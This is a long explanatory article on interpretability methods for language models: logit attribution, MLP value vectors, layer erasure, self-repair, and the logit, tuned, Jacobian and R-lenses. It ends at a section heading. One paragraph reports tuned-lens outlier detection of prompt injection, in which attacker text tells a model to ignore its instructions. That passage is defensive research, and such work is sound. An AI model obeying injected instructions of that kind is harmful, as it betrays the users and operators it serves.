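The full circuit has 26 heads, and most of them would show little direct effect in an attribution. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers' attention away from "John", and others detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. The task depends on components at earlier positions, but they have no direct effect on the prediction because their information must pass through attention to reach the last position. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name,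 "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23 percent of cases.

### Reading MLP neurons through W_U

MLP outputs can be split further. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and its output is a weighted sum of 3,072 fixed vectors, one per neuron:

MLP output = m_1 × v_1 + m_2 × v_2 + … + m_3072 × v_3072

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, while the coefficients m depend on the input. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call these vectors value vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Before division by the scale, a neuron contributes m × (row · v) to a logit. Because row · v is the same for every prompt, ranking the vocabulary by it gives a readout of the neuron without any input text.

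One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. To find out how typical this is, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 value vectors, counting a pattern only if it covered at least four tokens. The students matched 37 percent of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors with similar statistics. So value vectors do encode some information that can be decoded with W_U, but the students found no pattern for most of the top tokens.

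Individual value vectors were much more readable than whole MLP outputs. For whole outputs, the share was 46 percent, but most of those tokens were stopwords and punctuation. Without these, it was 11.8 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for individual value vectors, so a sum of readable vectors need not be readable itself.

Geva and colleagues thought their figures underestimated the number of concepts, partly because many tokens are pieces of words, which are hard to interpret in a list without context. Another model in their study, trained on Wikipedia, has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. For that model, the students matched 55 percent of top tokens. Whole words may well be easier to match, but the two models also differ in size, training text and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of word fragments.

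As a causal check, they increased the weight of ten value vectors in GPT-2, which reduced the toxicity of its generated text by almost half. This is evidence that the concepts annotators saw in at least those ten vectors affect what the model writes.

### Components that undo earlier ones

An attribution adds up to the correct total even if the individual contributions are misleading. Suppose an extra head in layer 1 of the toy model adds (1, 0) and an extra head in layer 2 adds (−1, 0). Together they leave the last state unchanged, but attribution would assign +2 to the first head and −2 to the second. The lens readout after layer 1 would also change, because the state there would be (1.5, 1.5) and "Yale" would no longer lead.

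There is reason to expect this in real models. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so space in it should be scarce. They saw hints that some attention heads and neurons perform "memory management" by reading information and writing its negative.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They measured how much of the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, remained in the residual stream later on. Nearly all of it was still there after the second layer. Then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91 percent of it.

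To confirm that these six heads were reacting to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the heads copy. This raised the share remaining after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two tokens.

They also built four prompts on which attribution fails. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model ranks " bottom" first and " top" second. According to attribution, head L0H2 substantially favours " bottom". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same across 300 random replacements. The head favoured " bottom" whatever the prompt contained, so it can't have been computing where the object was. For four other heads with high contributions, the same replacement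 changed the result drastically, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt.

Janiak and colleagues recommend adding patching experiments and using varied prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one token averages out. Varying the prompts takes little effort and would have revealed the problem with L0H2. However, their study covers one head in one small model, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is.

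Newer evidence suggests that partial erasure is widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tends to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which shows that the second layer responds to the first.

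The next layer removes almost exactly what the previous one added along only some of the main directions in that layer's output, and adds more along others. Numbers, dates and punctuation showed the most reversals. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as one layer adding candidates and the next removing the wrong ones. In their example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next, with more context, might remove the first two. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a readout taken between the two layers would include candidates that the next layer removes, especially often for tokens like "202" that are only part of a longer number.

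GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi do not show the pattern. Much of the early work on the lens and on attribution used GPT-2, so it may have overstated how well a layer's output survives. However, Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors, not contributions to logits. If a layer mostly removes content that barely affects any token's score, attribution would be more reliable than the cosines suggest.

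### Self-repair

Another difficulty is that when researchers remove a component to test its importance, other components can take over its role. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the model to fail. They selected eight of the heads that took over and named them backup name movers. Four of these had already resembled name movers before the knockout, and the rest had behaved in various other ways.

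McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally, they measured each layer's importance for the model's top token by attribution and by ablation. For ablation, they replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed all later layers.

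"The Hydra Effect" shows that attribution with a frozen scale equals the direct effect in causal analysis, which is the change in the logit if one component's output were set to zero and all others kept their values. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later layers. In most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

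Two reactions account for the gap. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the same token, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

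Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still repairs itself.

Self-repair and erasure both make a component's direct effect larger than its total effect. In erasure, a component adds x and a later one always cancels it by adding −x, so the first has no influence on the output even in a normal run. In self-repair, a later component adds x only when the first one is missing, so the first does supply x in a normal run. Attribution is misleading for erasure but right for self-repair, where ablation would wrongly suggest that the component doesn't matter. When an ablation changes nothing, one therefore also has to check what later components did in the intact model to tell the two cases apart.

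Removing early layers, by contrast, had a large total effect, though their direct effect was close to zero. They matter because later layers use their output, an indirect effect that direct logit attribution doesn't measure.

### A late change in letter counts

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses the lens to argue that models compute the correct answer and then suppress it. The prompts are letter-counting statements to complete, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers are split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33 percent expected by chance. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, while Llama 3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

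The study then applied the lens to about 100 prompts that each of these two models got wrong. At each point in the network, it subtracted the probability of the right count from the probability of the model's eventual answer. This gap widened near the end of the network. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9, and the last layer's MLP by 8. In Llama, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the change, widening the gap by 7.5 points.

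The study calls this suppression of the right answer, but the gap also widens if the wrong answer's logit rises while the right answer's stays the same. In the toy model, for example, the logit of "Yale" stayed the same when "Har" overtook it. Attribution would at least show which of the two logits the last MLP changed.

The study also doesn't use the final normalisation throughout, so the readouts before and after the last MLP are normalised differently. Part of the change between these readouts may come from the different gains and scales rather than from anything the MLP added.

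A separate patching experiment does support the finding for attention. In Qwen, copying one late head's output from a run that had the right information into a run that lacked it made the right answer less likely. The study found no comparable head that carries the count from the word to the end of the prompt.

The claim that the models know the count rests on probes, not on the lens. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict the count from a state. At the last token of the word, they were right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even for words that weren't in their training data. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. A probe learns its own directions, so it can find information that W_U doesn't read. The results show that the count is present in the states and that a default answer grows stronger in the last layers, but they don't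 show that the right count was ever the model's leading prediction.

### Targets of several tokens

In all these studies, the attributed quantity is the logit of one token at one position. A split "Harvard" has no such logit. In logarithms, the product of its two probabilities after "She studied at" becomes a sum:

log p("Harvard") = log p(" Har" at position 3) + log p("vard" at position 4)

One might hope to attribute each part and add the results. Suppose we compare "Harvard" with " Yale", assuming that " Yale" is a single token:

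log p("Harvard") − log p(" Yale") = [logit(" Har") − logit(" Yale")] + log p("vard" at position 4)

The bracket is a difference between two logits of the same state, so it splits neatly into contributions. The last term doesn't, because it is a single log-probability, which includes the softmax's sum over the vocabulary, and nothing cancels that sum. If "Yale" also had two fragments, we would subtract the log-probability of its second fragment, but that would come from a different text, with a different state and a different sum, so the two sums would not cancel either.

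The components at position 4 also perform a different task, because they receive " Har" as input. That fragment alone may provide much of the evidence for "vard", just as "Barack" is enough to suggest "Obama". A high contribution to "vard" would then show how the model completes a name it has already begun, but not why it produced that name rather than another.

Attribution at the second fragment is exact only for comparing two words that differ just in their last fragment. If "Harlem" were split into " Har" and "lem", its first fragment would cancel with that of "Harvard", leaving the difference between the logits of "vard" and "lem". For any other pair, the analyst has to choose one fragment, usually the first, because it is the only one the model predicts without any of the answer in its input. The result then applies to every word that begins with that fragment.

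Even a single token can be the wrong unit for attribution. In one of Janiak and colleagues' four prompts, "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist", the top two tokens are " Church" and " church". The difference between their logits, 0.94, accounts for the capital letter but not the word. Attributing the word itself would require combining both forms, but the logarithm of their summed probability doesn't split into contributions from the model's components.

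Most researchers avoid these problems by choosing tasks with single-token answers. Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* adopts their task partly because its single-token answers make success easy to score. The letter counts 1, 2 and 3 are also single tokens. McGrath and colleagues attribute whichever token the model ranks first, which is at best the first fragment of a longer answer. So the method has mostly been tried on answers common enough for the tokenizer to store as single tokens, and much less on the rare names and technical terms that it splits.

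## Why the lens fails at some layers, and the lenses built to correct it

The logit lens applies W_U, a matrix fitted to final states, to earlier states. Sometimes the readout is nonsense, as with "Garland" in GPT-2, and in some models most layers give nonsense. One possible reason is that early states use different coordinates from final states. Another is that the later layers add nearly the same vector for every prompt. Without that vector, the readout is biased toward some tokens and against others, whatever the text.

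The rotated toy model can show both faults. Its state after layer 1 is (1.5, −0.5), for which the lens gives "Har" a probability of 0.87. Suppose that layer 2 turns every state by 90 degrees and then adds (2, 0). The turn changes this state to (0.5, 1.5), and the addition gives the final state (2.5, 1.5). A lens can correct for the turn by multiplying the state by the matrix for that rotation. The constant (2, 0) raises the logit of "Har" by 4 and that of "the" by 2 after any prompt, so a lens without it gives "Har" too low a logit relative to "Yale". Adding (2, 0) to the turned state removes this bias, but the added vector contains no information about the prompt.

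### Models that the logit lens could not read

For GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI that the plain lens could hardly read, nostalgebraist's first remedy was to keep the last layer and delete only the layers in between:

softmax(W_U · norm(h_l + f_L(h_l)))

Here the last layer computes its output from the early state. This helped only partly. In a GPT-Neo-2.7B example, Belrose and colleagues still saw no interpretable readouts before layer 21.

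The logit lens has similar trouble with BLOOM and Meta's OPT 125M, both from 2022, where it often just returns the input token. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, it gives that token a very high probability at many layers. The same kind of plot can therefore show a tentative prediction in one model and only the input token in another.

To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over all positions in a large body of text, then did the same for the model's final predictions. An unbiased lens may be wrong at any one position, but its average for every token should match the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's average probability for each token. By comparison, the divergence between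 Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest models they compared in this way, was only 0.0068 bits, even though the two models differ greatly in quality.

Belrose and colleagues argue that, because of this bias, successive layers shouldn't be read as a model changing its mind as evidence comes in. A rational agent's beliefs can't move in a predictable direction, because if you know you will be more confident of something tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. Someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates at layer 10 could bet on them at the lens's odds and, in expectation, win without limit. So part of the change from one readout to the next is only the bias shrinking. The readouts are still useful for comparing the same token at the same layer in two prompts, since a bias that is the same for every prompt largely cancels.

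Belrose and colleagues also found evidence of a change in coordinates. They computed how the numbers in a state vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B and compared the results across layers. Two numbers with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With these removed, the statistics change smoothly and differ more between layers that are further apart. The final layer is the only one W_U was trained on, and its statistics often differ sharply from those just before it.

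### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives every layer its own matrix A_l and its own constant vector b_l:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h_l + b_l))

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. Here the matrix A_l can correct the coordinates, and the constant b_l can correct the bias. If A_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_l is zero, the formula is the logit lens. Training starts from these values and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise KL(final || tuned lens) on ordinary text, while the model stays fixed.

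The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token. A lens trained on the actual next token could improve by learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned, and its readouts would then partly reflect what the lens had learned.

Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues could fit all the layers of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. For a model as wide as GPT-2 1558M, A_l has 2.6 million numbers, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 80 million. They also tried learning a new unembedding matrix, but it needed much more training and often ended up with worse predictions.

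The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, with up to 20 billion parameters, and its bias was much lower. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger when the statistics of the two layers differed more (rank correlation −0.78), which supports the idea that drifting coordinates are part of the problem. Maps trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, raising the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

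Belrose and colleagues also tried the tuned lens on prompt injection, where text from an attacker tells a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, then ran standard outlier detectors on these records. This separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But an existing method that uses only the states of one middle layer did about as well, and the tuned lens beat it on just one task.

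Most of these results evaluate a lens by how closely it matches the model's output. This is sensible for studying when a prediction forms, but it can be misleading for studying what a state contains, since a lens that predicts the output well may hide whatever else is there.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks what would happen to later final states if the present state changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry is the rate at which one number in a final state changes with one number in h_l. The lens averages such tables:

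J_l = average of ∂h_L,t' / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

The logit lens is the case where J_l is the identity matrix. Because t' can be later than t, a token counts even if the state makes it more likely only several words later.

A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes what a state generally makes the model likely to output with the state's effect in that particular context. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate the two. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. They compute the derivatives by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working backwards through a network, with one backward pass for each number in the final state. In tests with known intermediate concepts, covered in the next section, ten prompts were enough for this lens to beat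 the other two.

They stopped at the second-to-last layer for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They think the last layer may be specialised for adjusting next-token probabilities. Using medians instead of means, or holding attention patterns fixed during the backward pass, made little difference overall.

The toy model shows how the three lenses differ. It has only one position, so there are no later positions to average over. Layer 2 turns every state and adds (2, 0). The derivative of a constant is zero, so J_1 contains only the turn. A fully trained tuned lens would learn both the turn and the addition.

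| Lens at layer 1 | Vector passed to W_U | Probabilities of Har, Yale, the |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (state unchanged) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 |
| Tuned lens (turned, plus the constant) | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| J-lens (turned) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

The tuned lens matches the final prediction exactly. The J-lens ranks "Yale" first because that token scores highest once the state is in the right coordinates. The logit lens's top token matches that of the final prediction only by accident.

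In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda gives a reason to prefer derivatives to a trained map. If a model is processing a text about basketball, its later layers will compute many related things. A map trained to predict the final state will learn to add those too, since they usually occur with "basketball". A derivative measures only the effect of slightly increasing "basketball", and such a small change doesn't trigger all this further processing.

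Nanda also notes in the review that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to the present position, it beat the logit lens only mildly in their measurements. Most of the measured gain came from including later positions. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the restricted version still looked better in practice at the earlier layers. Even so, much of the improvement may come from capturing what the model might say later, and less of it from correcting the coordinates in which the state is written.

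### How far the three lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. Each lens has a direction in the residual stream for every token. They measured the cosine between two lenses' directions for the same token and averaged it over the vocabulary. They also compared the lenses' readouts by KL divergence and by how often the top token was the same.

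| Depth | Directions | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lens nearly aligned (cosine about 0.9); J-lens almost at right angles to both | All noisy; top tokens almost never agree |
| About 38–58 | J-lens turns towards the logit lens (cosine from near 0 to about 0.7) | J-lens becomes readable; logit lens mostly doesn't; top tokens still rarely agree |
| About 62–92 | J-lens and logit lens close | J-lens and logit lens converge; tuned lens stays apart |
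| Last few layers | All aligned (cosine near 1) | All give the model's next token |

The tuned lens differs from the J-lens in that it tends to show the eventual output early. On a question about the colour of a planet, for instance, it gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the J-lens gave "color" and "Mars" first. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and say it captures much of what the J-lens does at the layers where it works.

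The tuned lens predicted the next token best of the three at every depth, as its training should ensure. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they didn't design the J-lens to anticipate the output. That is a fair defence, but it makes the J-lens harder to evaluate. Anyone can check whether a lens matches a model's output, on any text. Checking whether it finds an intermediate concept takes prompts for which someone already knows what the model has to work out, and such prompts are few and rather artificial.

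In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the next token much better than the logit lens, though the two have nearly the same directions. The cosine used to compare those directions covers only the matrices, not the constant b_l that the tuned lens adds. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, the divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero. So at these depths A_l is practically the identity matrix, and the whole gain comes from b_l, which is the same for every input.

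A constant can improve predictions because some tokens are much more common than others. A lens that always shifts probability towards commas and "the" will lower its average divergence from the model's output without using any information from the state. So tuned-lens performance that improves from the first layer onward is poor evidence that early states contain a rough prediction. Gurnee and colleagues checked this in only one model, so it may not hold for the models of 2023, but the check is easy to repeat because it only requires setting b_l to zero.

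### What an average of Jacobians measures

A single Jacobian gives the effect of a small change to one state in one context. The J-lens multiplies an average of many Jacobians by a whole state, which isn't a small change, so it isn't obvious what the product represents.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an analysis from Alibaba published in August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues relate the average Jacobian to the best linear fit. Suppose we choose one matrix and one constant to predict the average of present and later final states from h_l with the smallest squared error. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), that matrix is exactly the average Jacobian.

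An example with a single number h shows why the distribution matters. Suppose the later layers compute h³, which has a slope of 3h². If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and the best-fitting straight line also has a slope of 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the results are also 1 and −1, so the best line has a slope of 1. The fit depends only on the function's values at the points, while the average slope depends on how steep the function is there.

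Yan and colleagues distinguish the error due to non-Gaussian states from the error that any linear map must make when the later layers are nonlinear. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors are larger at earlier layers, which they offer as an explanation of why early J-lens readouts fail. More layers lie between an early state and the output, so a linear summary of those layers is less accurate.

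The best fit also includes a constant, which the J-lens leaves out, so the J-lens can't take the shortcut that the tuned lens takes in early layers. The result also limits Nanda's argument. If states were Gaussian, fitting a line to the same target and averaging the derivatives would give the same matrix. Any advantage of derivatives over such a fit must therefore come from how real states differ from a Gaussian distribution.

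*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) disputes the use of the Gaussian result because a transformer's states are far from Gaussian, with some numbers orders of magnitude larger than the rest. It also notes that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, the average of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right is a matrix of zeros. Ostrow and colleagues compared how strongly Jacobians stretch different directions in four open language models, and found that the average was visibly unlike the individual ones.

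They therefore ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the J-lens response is a product of three factors:

size of J_l · v = a × ρ_lag × ρ_context

The factor a is the average size of the response in later final states when the state moves along v. The other two factors, ρ_lag and ρ_context, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_lag is the share of the response that remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_context is the share of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. The equation is true by definition because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator of the one before. It doesn't assume that the states are Gaussian.

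A document's topic affects many later words in much the same way, so ρ_lag is high. Whether the next word is a noun or a verb changes from one position to the next, and the effects largely cancel. ρ_context is low for content that the model handles differently depending on what came before. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of "today is opposite day", which alters how the model must process everything after it. The J-lens will tend to miss such content even if it strongly affects the output. They tested their predictions mainly on an artificial task with hidden states arranged in rings, using small transformers and a mathematically optimal predictor, so it is unclear how large the factors are in a real language model.

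Position pairs also contribute less evenly to the average than the formula suggests. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs lay on the diagonal, where a state affects the prediction at its own position. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest values improved its recovery of intermediate concepts, which suggests that the remaining positions mostly add noise. Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the diagonal pairs from the rest to get one lens that shows the next token and another that shows longer-lasting concepts, but the two abilities rose and fell together.

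The text used to fit a lens can also affect its readouts. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text read the same state as words in different languages. A study that used only one of these lenses might conclude that the model "thinks" in that lens's language. As a control, the paper splits the unembedding matrix into features without using any text. The same feature dominated under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts, so the readouts seem to differ mostly in the language of the word and much less in what it refers to.

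### Changing the backward pass

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda suspected that early J-lens readouts are noisy because of how the derivatives are computed. For an early layer, the backward pass goes through nearly the whole network, and errors can build up along the way. *R-Lens* (August 2026) keeps the J-lens procedure but replaces three rules of the backward pass with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

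The first rule treats the scale in each normalisation as a constant, as direct logit attribution does. A true derivative is zero along the state's own direction, because doubling a state leaves its normalised version unchanged.

The second rule concerns the function that MLP neurons apply to their input z. In many current models this is SiLU, which multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. The rule treats this factor as a constant. At z = −2, the factor is 0.12, so the neuron's value is 0.12 × −2 = −0.24. Under the rule, the slope is also 0.12, so multiplying the slope by z gives the correct value. The true slope is −0.09, and multiplying that by −2 gives 0.18, which has the wrong sign.

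The third rule applies where an MLP multiplies two of its internal values, a and b. The derivative of the product ab is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. Multiplying the first derivative by a and the second by b, then adding the results, gives 2ab, twice the actual product, so the rule halves both derivatives.

Gurnee and colleagues justify the J-lens on the grounds that its matrix gives the effect of a small change. With these modifications, the matrix no longer does that. But a lens multiplies its matrix by a whole state, and the new rules suit that use better because they are designed to account for a value's full contribution.

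Blank, Bhatia and Nanda compared the lenses by how often a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest of each of the two types they tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. For some models that likewise use only part of their parameters per token, they also amplified one component's output by a constant and tried several values, so a little of the gain on those models may come from tuning.

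The R-lens showed some concepts much earlier than the J-lens did. At "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position. At early layers, R-lens readouts also contained far fewer tokens unrelated to the prompt than J-lens readouts did. *R-Lens* concludes that early layers contain content that can be put into words, and that the J-lens fails to show it.

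The examples have another possible explanation. The matrix for layer 2 summarises what all the later layers do to a state. If those layers regularly turn "sushi" into "Japan", the matrix could do the same, and the lens would list "Japan" even if the state at layer 2 encodes little more than the word "sushi". In nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept harmed the answers more than removing the J-lens direction did. This shows that the R-lens direction matters, but removing part of the representation of "sushi" would presumably harm the answers too. The typo is stronger evidence, because early layers are known to do work like combining the pieces of a misspelled word.

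### A test on GPT-2

An amateur researcher tried and failed to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 small and medium. The test compared how each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it lower than about 43rd.

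The contradiction is smaller than it seems. One measure was matching the next token, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens worst in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also lost on a second measure, which covers tokens up to five positions further on and is closer to the lens's purpose, but neither measure tests for unspoken concepts. The test used at most 150 text sequences to fit the lens, which is probably enough if ten suffice for Sonnet. The choice of model may matter more. The logit lens first succeeded on GPT-2, and the R-lens brought no gain on the smallest models either, so corrections of this kind may help only in larger ones.

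The test was more useful for showing that a lens can rank the right next token fairly high without extracting anything from the state. The bias in GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, the same under both lenses, and these amounts correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Real next tokens are often common ones, so the bias tends to raise their rank. Subtracting the fixed amounts at the earliest layer worsened the right token's typical rank from 43 to 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens.

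One variant of the J-lens, which kept only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in each J_l, seemed to improve on the logit lens, outperforming it at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as a comma or a space.

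## Whether a decoded token is a prediction or an unspoken step

In the question about a planet's colour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "red", but the logit lens and the J-lens both show "Mars" at some layers before they show "red". "Mars" isn't the next token, so it is wrong as a prediction. It looks more like an intermediate concept that the model must work out to reach the answer but doesn't say. It might also be a by-product that no later layer needs, and the readout would look the same in both cases.

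### Prediction, encoding and use

A decoded token can support a claim about prediction, encoding or use, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for "Mars" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model is about to output "Mars" | The model's real next-token probabilities, or the text it goes on to write |
| Encoding | The state contains the information that the planet is Mars | "Mars" appears when a prompt implies Mars, and not when a similar prompt implies another planet |
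| Use | Later layers rely on this information to arrive at "red" | A change to this part of the state changes the answer in the expected way |

Whether a decoded token predicts the model's output is easiest to check, because anyone who can run the model can compare the two. Whether the state encodes a concept is harder, because a lens may favour certain tokens whatever the text. A token is evidence of encoding only if it appears when the concept is involved and not otherwise. Showing that the model uses the concept requires altering the state and running the later layers to see what changes.

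Gurnee and colleagues separated encoding from prediction by telling Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the next token is "edly", but the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers and "edly" first only in the last few. In a larger set of such trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction, which rules out a constant bias towards it.

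However, in two of the three kinds of task, mentioning the concept in the prompt without any instruction was enough to put it at the top of the readout at least once in most trials. Telling the model to focus on the concept added only a little. A readout of "orange" may therefore show only that something in the prompt brought up oranges.

The J-lens also makes prediction harder to rule out, because it averages over later positions. Yan and colleagues describe its readout as an expectation over anticipated future outputs, so a token could rank highly because the model is likely to say it five words later. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a J-lens direction forces the model to say its word. They added the direction for "lightning" to the model's states over a user message saying that a thought might have been implanted in the model. The model said "lightning" only when its answer reached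 the point of naming the thought. The direction seems to make a word available to the model without forcing the model to say it.

### Six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept

In the planet example, the logit lens gives only meaningless fragments below layer 58, where the J-lens shows "color". Someone using only the logit lens would miss that the state already encodes the kind of answer the question calls for. When the model has to work out 3² − 2 silently, both lenses show "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gives mostly noise throughout.

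Gurnee and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate how the lenses differ, so we can't use them to estimate how often the difference matters. To measure that, they assembled six sets of prompts, called multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt requires a known concept, always a single-token word, that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They apply the lens at one chosen position and base the score on the best rank the concept reaches at any layer.

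Suppose a lens gives four concepts best ranks of 1, 3, 8 and 40. It recovers 25 percent of them if only first place counts and 75 percent if the top ten count. The final score combines the recovery rates at many cutoffs, spaced logarithmically by rank, and equals 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association prompts and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry prompts it recovered almost nothing.

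This measure rewards hits but doesn't count false positives. With 25 layers and the top ten tokens at each, a concept has up to 250 places to appear, and the score doesn't penalise a lens for filling the others with concepts the model never computes. This matters in practice because nobody knows the right concept beforehand. A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* mentions Nanda's warning to expect false positives.

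*The Jacobian lens*, an unsigned chapter of an online tutorial, gives the ranking some outside support. It reports a run on the same six sets in which the J-lens again beat the logit lens on every one, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on the typo prompts. But the run reused Anthropic's prompts, so it doesn't test whether the J-lens would still score higher on concepts chosen by another team.

### Why the best predictor hides the intermediate step

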